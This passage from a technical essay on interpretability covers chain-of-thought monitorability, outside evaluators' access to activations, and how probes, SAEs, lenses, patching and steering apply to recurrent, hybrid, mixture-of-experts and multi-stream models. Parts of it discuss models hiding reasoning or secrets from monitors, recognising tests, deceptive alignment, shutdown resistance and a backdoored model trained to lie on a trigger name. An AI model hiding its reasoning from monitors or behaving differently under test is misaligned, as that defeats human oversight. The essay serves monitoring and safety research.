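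But written reasoning shows only the model's output. For each token, the model computes a vector at every layer and then outputs a single vocabulary entry. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, fewer than $2^{17}$, so a token carries at most 17 bits of information. In the 70-billion-parameter version, one layer's vector has 8,192 numbers, which at 16-bit precision take up $8{,}192 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ bits. Much of that is probably redundant, but there is clearly room for a model to compute things it never writes down. The training episodes with the grader may be examples.

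A model may also leave something out of its reasoning because someone asked it to. Anthropic tested this by giving models a secret password and telling them never to reveal it, even in their reasoning, while an investigator tried to extract it. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the secret best, but no model was particularly reliable over long conversations. This weakness helps monitors that read the reasoning, but they would lose that advantage if models got better at keeping secrets.

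There are signs that written reasoning is becoming less useful to observers. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the monitorability of this reasoning, meaning how well an observer can use it to detect what a model is doing, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Customers have less to go on than OpenAI's own monitors if they see only a summary, which may leave out an important sentence. Models that reason without text produce no written reasoning for anyone to check.

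Activations do not have to pass through this bottleneck, but they are harder to interpret. Activations and text are most useful together, for instance when a verbalizer's description of the activations mentions a grader and the text does not. Only someone with access to both can notice such a difference.

### Do outside evaluators get activations?

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. It is unclear whether these evaluators will be able to read activations. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but evaluators can do a lot of testing with text alone. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card section by section. METR's report is in the part on capabilities, and the UK institute's testing is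 in the alignment chapter, before the analysis of the model's internals. This placement is what one would expect if both had studied only the model's behaviour, though it doesn't rule out deeper access.

Reviewers without special access must rely on what developers publish. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are but does not evaluate the models directly. Such a review can point out that a card omits a limitation, but it cannot establish whether the label "strategic manipulation" accurately describes a feature.

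That is the best argument for wider access. The company that sells the model currently also chooses the features and transcripts, and decides which examples to publish. Anthropic describes its flagged episodes as a few of many. An outside evaluator who could read the model's activations could run a different probe on the same transcripts. One who could also change the activations could repeat the subtraction experiment on the final version of the model. The argument gets stronger as models get better at recognising tests, because behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of behaviour elsewhere. Barez and colleagues also warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

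One reason for developers to refuse access to a model's activations is that they would make the model easier to copy. An imitator could train on thousands of numbers per token at every layer instead of on the text alone. Anthropic already tries to prevent people from training other models on Claude's outputs, which it calls illicit distillation.

Another concern is misuse. Anyone who can change a model's activations can try to remove the vector behind refusals. This matters for a company that gives only verified organisations access to Mythos and uses classifiers to block high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to Fable. Internal transcripts may also contain confidential material, and a detailed account of how a developer monitors a model could help someone evade the monitoring. A less respectable reason for restricting access is that outsiders might find something embarrassing.

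These objections are convincing against offering activations to every customer, but much weaker against giving access to a few vetted evaluators working on the developer's own machines. An evaluator could choose the prompts and supply a probe, and the developer could run the model and return only the scores. This would protect the weights and most of the information in the activations, though somebody would have to check that the requested scores did not reveal too much. NDIF, the shared research service, already runs researchers' experiments remotely on open models.

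A looser form of cooperation already exists. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the workspace study, including two neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory behind it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several rounds of exchanges between the two neuroscientists and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, during which the study changed partly in response to their questions. This is more than reviewers of a finished paper usually get, but it depends on the goodwill of the company under review. A formal agreement would have to specify which layers the evaluator may read, whether they may also change activations, and who decides what gets published. It should also include an experiment with a known result, so the evaluator can check that the scores come from the right model.

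## Which tools survive when attention and feed-forward layers are replaced?

An evaluator needs to know what a model's layers compute before deciding which ones to ask to read. In many current models, developers have replaced standard attention or the standard feed-forward network with alternatives that need less memory or processing. With most of these replacements, a layer still updates the residual stream as $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$, and only $F_l$ is new. A probe or lens that reads $x_l$ therefore has a good chance of working as before, but a tool that traces information through $F_l$ may need new mathematics. The next section covers the further problems with designs that also change the path between layers.

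### Attention with a smaller memory

To write the next token, a standard transformer needs the keys and values of every earlier token, and the server keeps them all in a cache. Grouped-query attention shrinks this cache. In Llama 3.1 8B, where four query heads share each set of keys and values, it is a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. If head $i$ uses set $g(i)$, its attention weights are

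$$a^{(i)}_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q^{(i)}_t \cdot k^{(g(i))}_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Each head still has its own weights, so attribution graphs need no changes. Patching becomes coarser, though, because replacing the key at "Dallas" alters four heads at once. To test a single head, a researcher has to change its query or its output instead.

DeepSeek V3 goes further and derives the keys and values of all heads from one short vector per token:

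$$c_s = W_D x_s, \qquad k^{(i)}_s = W_K^{(i)} c_s, \qquad v^{(i)}_s = W_V^{(i)} c_s$$

The model's published configuration lists 128 heads, with keys and values of 128 numbers each. Storing them all would take 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. The vector $c_s$ holds 512 numbers, plus a small separate part for the token's position. The server doesn't have to compute the keys, because $q \cdot (W_K c_s) = (W_K^{\top} q) \cdot c_s$. If it skips them, a hook on the keys has nothing to record, although a researcher can still calculate them from $c_s$ afterwards.

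In sliding-window attention with a window of $w$ tokens, position $t$ attends only to positions $s$ with $t - w < s \leq t$. About 85 percent of Gemma 3's layers work this way, according to the TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*. If the window is 1,024 tokens and "Dallas" is 3,000 tokens back, information from it must pass through at least three windowed layers, or one layer with full attention, to reach the current position. No windowed layer's attention map would show a direct link from the current position to "Dallas", so a researcher has to follow the whole path.

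The most awkward variant for circuit analysis is learned selection. DeepSeek V3.2 has a small extra network, the indexer, that scores every earlier token:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\, \text{ReLU}\big(q'_{t,j} \cdot k'_s\big)$$

The main attention then covers only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and every other token gets a weight of exactly zero. An attribution graph that holds the attention weights fixed also holds this selection fixed, so it cannot show why a token was selected. Patching an earlier layer can change the selection, so a token may suddenly start or stop influencing the answer. These conclusions follow from the equations, not from experiments.

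Fused kernels such as FlashAttention don't change the mathematics of attention, only how the GPU carries it out. With $z_{t,s}$ for the scaled score of a pair of tokens, the output is

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{s} e^{z_{t,s}}\, v_s}{\sum_{s} e^{z_{t,s}}}$$

The GPU can compute attention block by block without storing the scores, which saves a lot of memory. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the full table of attention weights for 32 heads takes up about 69 GB per layer at 16-bit precision. TransformerLens switches many models to slower "eager" attention code that keeps the weights, and its documentation warns of small numerical differences from the fast version. The weights for only the last token of the same text, which is the case vLLM Hook handles in its Granite example, take up about 2 MB per layer.

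### Layers with a running state

Attention maps were among the first things researchers studied in transformers. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that individual heads of BERT, an early Google model, linked verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners with over 75 percent accuracy, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). Linear-attention and state-space layers have no attention map to examine.

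It is easiest to see why by starting from attention and dropping the softmax. The output becomes $\sum_{s \leq t} (q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s$. Since $q_t$ is the same in every term, the layer can add up the products $v_s k_s^{\top}$ in one matrix $S$ while it goes through the text, and multiply by the query only at the end. Most designs also shrink the old contents by a decay factor $a_t$ at each step:

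$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The state $S_t$ has the same size after ten tokens as after a million. That is the attraction of the design, and also the problem for interpretability, because the layer has merged all earlier tokens into one matrix. In this simple case, however, one can unroll the recursion and recover an equivalent map:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \leq t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} a_r\Big)(q_t \cdot k_s)$$

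Suppose the decay factor is always 0.9 and the query's dot product with each key is 2. A token one step back has a weight of 1.8, and a token twenty steps back about 0.24. Unlike ordinary attention weights, these can be negative and don't sum to one, so they can't be read as shares of a total.

Newer layers make the map harder to compute and to interpret. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in Qwen3.5, partly erases what the state already holds under a similar key before it writes the new value:

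$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The number $\beta_t$ controls how much the layer erases and writes. An equivalent weight for "Dallas" still exists, but it contains a product of matrices, one for each token since, so it depends on all the later keys. The map also describes only part of the layer. Mamba, the best-known state-space design, mixes neighbouring tokens in a short convolution before the state update and applies a gate after it.

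Replacing attention with a recurrent layer also makes interventions harder to target. An attention layer caches the key and value for "Dallas" separately from those of other tokens, so an experimenter can change them at any later point. A recurrent layer merges this information into its state, so swapping the state replaces everything the layer has kept from the text so far. The experimenter can still patch the input at "Dallas" and rerun the rest of the prompt. Barez and colleagues list tracing causal effects across state updates among the questions that research on transformers has not addressed.

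### Early tests on recurrent models

In 2024 it was unclear whether any of the standard tools would work on such models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried three of them on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design. They compared the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text.

The steering test used the usual difference-of-means vectors and two-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and resistance to being shut down. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in either model. RWKV responded less strongly but more consistently than Llama 2. These figures come from the best layer in each case, so the effects would probably be smaller if the layer had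 to be chosen in advance.

Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because the state offers a second place to intervene. They computed a difference of means for the state as well:

$$v_S = \text{mean}(S_l \mid \text{behaviour present}) - \text{mean}(S_l \mid \text{behaviour absent})$$

This worked, but using both vectors together helped only slightly more than using one, perhaps because changing the residual stream already alters the state. A practical advantage of the state vector is that it can be added just once, whereas ordinary steering adds the vector again at every new token. In one example, the experimenters added a vector for French at the last token before RWKV's answer, and the model wrote its whole story about dogs in French.

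Lenses carried over well to the recurrent models. As in transformers, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. In Mamba's early layers, the logit lens returned the input token instead of a prediction. This happened because Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a design choice unrelated to recurrence. A vector that has barely changed since the embedding therefore decodes to the input token.

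For the third test, the experimenters fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to give false answers whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correct ones when it contained "Alice". They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice". On hard questions with "Bob", the probes still identified the correct answer with an AUROC above 70 percent, even though the model's output was wrong. The probes performed similarly in BTLM, the transformer.

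All three methods transferred because they need little more than a residual stream. The experiments did not test circuit analysis, and they used models that were small even for 2024.

### Do recurrent models learn the same features?

If Mamba and a transformer represent text with mostly the same features, labels and hypotheses from one could help interpret the other. In 2024, Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared the two architectures by training SAEs on Mamba and on Pythia, a family of small transformers. For each feature, they found the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most, and the matches showed broad agreement.

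Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, made a similar comparison on ten million tokens of Wikipedia, with the smallest Mamba (130 million parameters) and the smallest standard Pythia (70 million). They took activations from the middle layer of each model and recorded only whether a feature was active on a token. Their measure of similarity between a Mamba feature $m$ and a Pythia feature $p$ is the Jaccard index, the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is:

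$$J(m,p) = \frac{|A_m \cap A_p|}{|A_m \cup A_p|}$$

A Mamba feature counted as aligned if its best match scored above 0.35. By this standard, 12,285 of 12,288 features (99.98 percent) were aligned.

That number is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The best matches all scored between 0.234 and 0.411, and Nagaraj and colleagues chose their thresholds after seeing this range. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, a score of 0.35 means they share about 519 of them. The study also has no baseline for chance, as Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge. Two unrelated features each active on half of all tokens would score $0.25/0.75 \approx 0.33$. SAE features are normally much rarer than that, but the study counts any activation above zero, however small, so a comparison with random pairs is still needed.

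The dictionaries also differ in size. The team used an existing dictionary of 32,768 features for Pythia and trained one of 12,288 for Mamba. A larger Pythia dictionary gives each Mamba feature more candidates to match. It also tends to split broad features into narrow ones, which could explain one of the study's examples. One Pythia feature was active only on the line break after a time of day in a table. Its Mamba counterpart was active on such times too, but also on slashes in web addresses, hyphens in "K-12" and capital letters in foreign words. Nagaraj and colleagues suspect that Mamba's limited state forces it to represent unrelated things together. A dictionary with fewer than half as many features could have the same effect, and one pair of features is not enough evidence to choose between the two explanations.

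### Steering Mamba to perform better

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used the equivalent attention map for a practical purpose. From Mamba's parameters they computed how strongly each token influences each later one, averaged this over the heads, and used the result to weight the hidden states. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, several measurements pointed to layer 20 as a bottleneck through which much of the information has to pass. They then multiplied selected activations there by a constant while the model was running:

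$$\tilde{h}_j = c_j h_j, \qquad c_j \in \{1, 2, 5\}$$

The team multiplied activations by 5 if removing them lowered next-token accuracy by more than 2 percent, and by 2 if removing them made less difference. They tuned these numbers on general text, not on the benchmarks. Across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, performance rose by 8.27 percent on average. On a test that hides one fact in a long document, the small Mamba improved from 84 to 92 percent.

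A gain from such a crude change is surprising, and it suggests that the equivalent map can at least help find a layer worth changing. But the selection covered 668 of the layer's 768 dimensions, so the intervention comes close to amplifying the whole layer and is very different from steering towards a concept such as refusal. Mohan and colleagues also retrained Mamba with a modified design to confirm the bottleneck, and the new version did better on long texts. They made seven modifications at once, so the result does not show which of them helped.

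In the same study, disturbing selected dimensions of these activations in Mamba raised perplexity on prompts about factual relations by between 46 percent (for continents) and 475 percent (for capitals). Disturbing what the experimenters took to be the corresponding parts of GPT-2 Small lowered perplexity for seven of nine relations. The contrast is large, but a transformer has no exact counterpart to the activations that control Mamba's state, and the disturbance in GPT-2 Small probably missed the parts that store the facts, since it improved predictions for most of the relations.

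### What the two kinds of layer do in a hybrid

A fixed-size state cannot hold every detail of a long text, and purely recurrent models are bad at copying from earlier in the prompt, so developers often keep a few ordinary attention layers. Current models with this hybrid design include Alibaba's Qwen3.5, IBM's Granite-4.0-H, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear. Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for each ordinary one, and the smaller Granite models have 4 ordinary attention layers out of 40.

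Only the ordinary attention layers have readable attention weights, so a researcher might hope that these layers perform the computations worth explaining. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, tested this with a simple lookup task. The prompt lists eight pairs such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood" and asks for the value of "mango". Retrieval stayed at chance when they cut Qwen3.5-9B off anywhere before layer 19, an attention layer, and jumped to two thirds of its full level when they included that layer. In the intact model, layer 19 puts 83 percent of its attention from the final position on the correct pair.

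So far this supports the hope, but the attention map shows only where the layer attends, not what produced the query that directs it there. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions. They then copied the output of one block of linear-attention layers, at the final position, from the first run into the second. When they copied the output of the block directly before layer 19, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99 of 100 pairs. Copying any other block's output had no effect. Copying the recurrent state of the block before layer 19 also worked. Linear attention therefore determines which information ordinary attention retrieves.

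Simply removing that block would have been misleading, because later attention layers made up for the loss. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent, although the model's preference for the right answer halved and layer 19's attention to the correct pair fell from 83 to 6 percent. In smaller models without this redundancy, removal reduced accuracy to 13 percent in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in a small Granite model. The first block has a different role. Retrieval failed almost completely without it, but a linear map applied to each token separately could replace it for this task.

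The lookup mechanism seems to be fairly general. Replacing the relevant block in Granite, which uses a Mamba-type layer, with the one from Qwen3.5-9B brought retrieval back to between 92 and 94 percent without changing either model's weights. The two models' residual streams have different coordinates, so the swap must translate between them, and the result would be weaker evidence that the mechanism is general if that translation accounted for much of the recovery. In larger Qwen models, the lookup is spread over a chain of blocks, each preparing the query for the next attention layer.

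Activation patching thus still works in hybrids, at least when two prompts line up token by token, as they do here. An attribution graph that follows only the ordinary attention layers would include the lookup of "mango" but not the step that selected it. To include that step, the graph's builder would have to hold the recurrent layers' decay factors, keys and queries fixed and trace influence through the unrolled sum.

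### When a router chooses the feed-forward network

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router scores the small feed-forward networks, or experts, for each token, keeps the best few and adds up their outputs with weights:

$$g = \text{softmax}(W_r x), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

$T(x)$ is the set of experts with the highest scores. The details vary, and some models recompute the weights over the selected experts only. If the router chooses 8 of 256 experts, the number of possible sets in one layer is

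$$\binom{256}{8} \approx 4 \times 10^{14}$$

This count ignores any constraints on routing, such as a rule that all chosen experts must come from a few groups. Two such layers allow about $1.7 \times 10^{29}$ combinations.

A probe on the residual stream can be used as usual in a mixture-of-experts model. However many experts the router picks, and whichever ones they are, their weighted sum is added to the residual stream as a single vector of the same length. A circuit, by contrast, is a set of specific components that carry out a behaviour, so it can depend on the routing. If the router sends "Dallas" and "Oakland" to different experts, a circuit found on a prompt about one city may include components that don't run on a prompt about the other.

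In practice the model uses far fewer routes than are mathematically possible. In *Beyond the Previous Layer*, Li, Tahara and Sei (2026) predicted the router's scores in the OLMoE model from the experts it had chosen in earlier layers. One previous layer explained about 60 percent of the variation, and eleven layers explained 67 percent. The choices are therefore far from independent, but they aren't predictable enough to reduce the search to a handful of routes. Because adding earlier layers improves the prediction, an analyst also can't treat each choice as depending only on the one before.

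Routing also complicates activation patching, as Barez and colleagues point out. Suppose a model uses its eight highest-scoring experts, and the eighth scores 2.00 while the ninth scores 1.98. A patch that raises the ninth score by 0.03 replaces one expert with another, and the output jumps. The researcher can't tell how much of the effect came from the patched activation and how much from the switch. One remedy is to run the patch twice, once with free routing and once with the original experts forced. If the preference for "Austin" over "Sacramento" falls by 5 with free routing and by 3 with forced experts, the change of experts accounts for the other 2. Forcing the experts resembles holding attention fixed in an attribution graph and has the same limitation, because the resulting explanation leaves out why the model used these experts.

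### Are experts easier to understand?

On an optimistic view, the experts in these models might divide the work in a way that people can follow, with one for medicine and another for French. The architecture itself would then provide the kind of interpretable parts that SAEs use a lot of compute to try to find. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found some support for this in toy networks with ten experts. Experts that represented more features cleanly handled fewer inputs overall, but generally more of the inputs that contained their features.

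*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared real models by training probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. Each probe could use only $k$ neurons from an expert or from a dense feed-forward layer. If a probe succeeds with one neuron, that neuron represents the concept fairly cleanly. Across 12 models, probes did better on expert neurons than on dense ones, and the gap was largest at $k = 1$. Probes also did better on models that use a smaller fraction of their experts per token. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses 25 percent.

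The comparison favours experts to some degree. Each concept's reported score comes from the best layer and, in a mixture-of-experts model, from the best expert in that layer. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer, so it has many more chances to produce one good neuron. Each expert's probes also used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert. Still, OLMoE beat a dense model from the same family with about as many total parameters, so size alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

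*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) offers another hint in the same direction, from a test of which features respond to specific two-word phrases. In dense models, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the figure for neurons was 20.1 percent.

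Shabalin and Piotrowski's main finding is that, in transcoders for dense models, over half of the feature activations in late layers came from features that closely match a single neuron, both in what they read and in what they write. They also found that a small set of the most active neurons, after a linear correction, preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. If neurons can replace transcoder features in much of the analysis, researchers can start studying a new architecture without training a transcoder for each layer. For an expert layer, the transcoder would also have to imitate the jumps in output that occur when the router switches experts. In early layers few transcoder features match neurons, so using neurons instead is less promising there.

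Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. For each expert, a language model wrote a one-sentence description based on the 20 passages in which the expert's weighted output was largest. A second model used the description to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The descriptions are narrow. For example, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language, and another continues the names of chemicals.

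To check the labels, the team wrote new sentences that should activate a given expert and promote a particular word. The expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to that word. In OLMoE, however, only eight experts run on each token, so being in the top eight only shows that the router chose the expert. On unrelated sentences, the router skipped the expert 80 percent of the time, but it would skip a randomly picked expert on 87.5 percent of tokens anyway. The test is good evidence that the labels predict routing. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the team calculated each expert's contribution without switching any expert off.

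### Many small jobs in one expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They looked for the 20 SAE features that best predict whether the router chooses an expert, and sorted the features' labels into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one coherent subject would have all its features in one group. With random features, one would expect

$$50\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

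groups. The averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance but a long way from having one subject. Lasy and colleagues argue that this is useful for the model. Tokens about chemistry and tokens about football rarely interfere with each other, so one expert can serve both, much as one neuron can store two features that are seldom active together. Training also pushes in this direction, because developers usually penalise routers for sending too many tokens to the same expert. If a batch contains mostly medical text, the router has to spread it over many experts.

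Descriptions that combine several features predicted routing better than descriptions based on the tokens an expert receives. The combined descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for the token-based ones, and reached 0.60 on OLMoE. This is progress, but they still miss a lot on gpt-oss-20b.

The two studies partly disagree because they describe different things. The bracket-closing label comes from the passages where an expert's output was largest, while *RouterInterp* tries to account for every token the router sends to an expert. In earlier work on neurons, strong activations similarly fit a label, while weaker ones occurred across a wider range of text. An expert also contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, which can each have a clear theme even if their combined output does not. That would explain how one study found neurons with clear themes while the other found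 experts with mixed ones.

Other work gives little reason to expect broad subject specialists. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites several analyses in which experts served unrelated purposes and routing matched human subject areas only weakly. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing by geometry. The router is a linear map, so two tokens with similar residual-stream vectors get similar scores:

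$$\lVert W_r x - W_r x' \rVert \leq \lVert W_r \rVert\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

In deeper layers of the five models studied, even unrelated texts activated nearly the same experts, so a list of chosen experts is a poor guide to a conversation's topic. The router computes its choice from $x$ with a linear map, so a monitoring log of those choices contains nothing that is not already in the residual stream, where a probe can use the full vector. The log is much smaller, which might be a reason to keep it.

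### Which tool survives which change

Researchers have already used probes, SAEs and steering on models that combine several of these designs. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the models in the lie-detection timings, combines compressed keys, learned token selection and experts. Goodfire trained its SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, which also has experts. In the table, "tested" marks results from an experiment in this section or an earlier one, and the other entries follow from the equations.

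| Tool | Attention variants and fused kernels | State-space and linear-attention layers | Hybrid models | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Works unchanged | Works, tested on Mamba | Should work unchanged | Works unchanged |
| SAE | Works unchanged | Works, tested on small models | Should work, one dictionary per place | Works on the residual stream, tested on Kimi K2 Thinking |
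| Transcoder | Not affected | Can replace a feed-forward layer, not the state update | Same limit in the recurrent layers | Has to imitate the router's jumps; neurons may be an alternative |
| Lens | Works unchanged | Works, tested on Mamba and RWKV | Should work unchanged | Should work unchanged |
| Activation patching | Works, but shared keys change several heads at once, and a patch can alter learned selection | Works on inputs and outputs; swapping the state swaps all earlier text | Works, tested on Qwen3.5 | Works, but a patch can change which experts run |
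| Attribution graph | Needs recalculated weights, and leaves out why the model selected a token | Needs an equivalent map for each layer | Needs both kinds of map | Needs fixed routing, and leaves out why the router chose these experts |
| Steering vector | Works unchanged | Works, tested on Mamba and RWKV, also on the state | Should work unchanged | Works, tested on Kimi K2 Thinking, but may change routing |

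## What happens when the path of computation itself changes?

The replacements described so far keep a single residual stream. In 2026, several large open-weight models changed the stream itself. DeepSeek V4, Tencent's Hy4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next carry four streams in parallel, and each layer of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes a learned mixture of earlier layers' outputs. Other designs depart further from the standard transformer by running the same layers several times, reasoning in vectors instead of words, or writing a whole passage at once.

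### Four streams instead of one

Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, give each token $n$ residual streams. The state becomes a matrix $X_l$ with one row per stream, and a layer updates it as

$$X_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l X_l + (H^{\text{post}}_l)^{\top} F_l\big(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l\big)$$

Here $l$ counts attention and feed-forward layers separately. $H^{\text{pre}}_l$ holds $n$ weights that combine the streams into the layer's input vector, and $H^{\text{post}}_l$ holds $n$ weights for adding the layer's output back to the streams. The mixer $H^{\text{res}}_l$ is an $n \times n$ matrix that moves information between streams without passing through the layer. All three can vary from token to token.

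Unrestricted mixers make training unstable because their effects multiply. If each one amplified the signal by 10 percent, 86 in a row would amplify it about 3,600-fold. *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) solved this by requiring every mixer to be a matrix with no negative entries, whose rows and columns each sum to one. Such a matrix can move signal between streams but cannot amplify it overall.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the whole V4 series uses this constrained version. The model card for Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* lists four residual streams in a model with 770 billion parameters. Tencent's variant fixes the mixer to the identity matrix, so the streams never mix directly. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) also describes a design with four streams and no mixer, which reads the streams through a gate that scales each number separately. The design has therefore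 spread beyond research models.

The constraint on the mixers helps with interpretation too. Because the columns of $H^{\text{res}}_l$ sum to one, mixing leaves the sum of the streams, $s_l$, unchanged:

$$s_{l+1} = s_l + c_l\, F_l\big(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l\big)$$

$c_l$ is the total of the write weights. The sum of the streams thus grows layer by layer like an ordinary residual stream. Because each mixer's rows sum to one, a steering vector added equally to all four streams passes through the mixers unchanged. If a researcher adds it to only one stream, its effect depends on how heavily each later layer reads from that stream.

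### What four streams mean for a probe, an SAE and a lens

With four streams of width $d$, the state for one token has $4d$ numbers. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, that is $4 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}384$, and in Hy4 it is $4 \times 6{,}144 = 24{,}576$. "The activation at layer 20" could now mean one of the streams, all of them together, their sum, or the combination that the layer takes as input.

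What a researcher finds can depend on where they place the probe. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the first stream, −1 in the second and 0 in the other two. The sum is zero, so a probe on the sum would miss the concept. A layer with read weights of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 would receive it at strength $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, so a probe on that layer's input could detect it. A probe on all $4d$ numbers could too, but it has four times as many weights to fit and needs more labelled examples to avoid learning chance patterns in the training set.

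For an SAE, the main cost is size. A dictionary of 32,768 features for one stream of V4-Flash has about 268 million encoder and decoder weights, and one for all four streams has about 1.07 billion. Four separate dictionaries would cost the same in total, but someone would then have to work out which features in them correspond. A crosscoder avoids this matching. It computes one list of feature strengths $z$ from all the streams and rebuilds each stream $i$ with its own decoder:

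$$\hat{x}^{(i)} = W^{(i)}_{\text{out}}\, z$$

A lens has a different problem, because the four streams together hold $4d$ numbers and the unembedding matrix accepts only $d$. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applies the logit lens to each stream separately, which yields four lists of words that may differ. Another option is to combine the streams at the layer being read, the same way the model combines them before its final output. The Jacobian lens extends most naturally, because its matrix $J_l$ would become $d \times 4d$ and measure how all four streams affect the final vector.

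| Tool | One stream | All four streams | The vector a layer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | $d$ weights, misses what only other streams hold | $4d$ weights, needs more examples | $d$ weights, sees only what this layer takes in |
| SAE | One dictionary per stream, features to match afterwards | One crosscoder, four times the size | One dictionary per layer, blind to information stored for later |
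| Lens | Four lists of words | Needs a rule or a learned matrix to combine the streams | Decodes a mixture that may not suit the output step |

### How trained models use their streams

These choices would matter little if the layers used almost only one stream. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found something close to this in small four-stream models, where one stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote. The researchers trained crosscoders at six depths and assigned each feature to the stream where its decoder vector was longest. From layer 4 onwards, most features belonged to the dominant stream. But that stream also had by far the largest activations, and a crosscoder trained on unscaled activations would favour it for that reason alone.

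Similar-looking streams can also differ in importance. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, set two streams to zero and then restored one of them. They measured how much of the damage this repaired:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{one restored}}}{D_{\text{both removed}}}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and original predictions. Peng and colleagues measured changes in the whole distribution of next tokens instead of counting correct answers because the model was weak and passed the check for knowing the answer on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. When they removed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 repaired 82 percent of the damage and restoring stream 1 only 67 percent, although the two streams held similar representations.

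A much larger model behaves differently. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and therefore 86 places where attention or a feed-forward network reads from the streams. They turned the weights at each place into shares $p_j$ that sum to one and computed an effective number of streams:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

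For example, shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give 1.85. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, but the favoured streams changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominated 32 of the 44 reading places in the first 22 layers, and streams 2 and 3 dominated 36 of the 42 in the later layers. A probe on stream 0 would therefore follow a heavily used stream in early layers and usually a lightly used one later.

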